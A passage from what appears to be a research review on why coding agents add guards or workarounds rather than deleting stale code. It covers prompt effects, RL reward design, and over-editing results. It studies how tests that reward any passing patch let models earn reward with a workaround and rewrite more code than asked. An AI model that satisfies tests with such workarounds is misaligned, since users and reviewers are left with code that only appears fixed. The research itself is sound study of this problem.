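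The prompt's wording had a large effect. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5 per cent of the tasks when it received only the bug report. Telling it to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered this to 47.5 per cent, and adding that it could stop if there was nothing to fix raised it to 88.5 per cent. However, this permission also made the agent more likely to stop when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug.

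Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. A bias towards making changes doesn't by itself favour adding over deleting, because a deletion is also a change. It could explain why models alter code outside the lines they were told to remove, but to explain Guard-and-Go it must be combined with an additive habit, as Ebrahimi and colleagues propose. Their instruction against workarounds had little effect, but they gave it to models that had already been told to delete something. In a SWE-bench repair, where the model isn't told this, telling it that removing code is an acceptable fix might have more effect.

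### Tests that reward either repair

Training can also preserve these habits by rewarding any patch that passes the tests. If the tests don't check that the old code is gone, a model gets the same reward for adding a guard as for deleting the code, so training doesn't favor deletion.

*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of reward affects the size of repairs. In its experiments, models trained with a reward for correctness alone to fix programs in Python and Verilog, a hardware design language, fixed more bugs as training went on, but they also rewrote more and more of the surrounding code. The experiments didn't measure how much old code the models left in place, so this is evidence about over-editing in general.

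Training can correct the tendency to rewrite too much. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to make minimal repairs, reinforcement learning worked better on unfamiliar kinds of bug than training on example answers, which mostly taught the models the patterns in those examples. The deletion pilot used example answers, so reinforcement learning might also be better for teaching a model where to stop deleting.

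But a reward for small edits, like a reward for using few tokens, could make models avoid deletion even more when the stale code is long. Zhu and colleagues' study doesn't have this problem because its bugs need changes to at most two lines. To favour a long deletion over a short guard, the reward would have to check that the old code is gone and the rest of the file is intact, as CanItDelete's scoring program already does.
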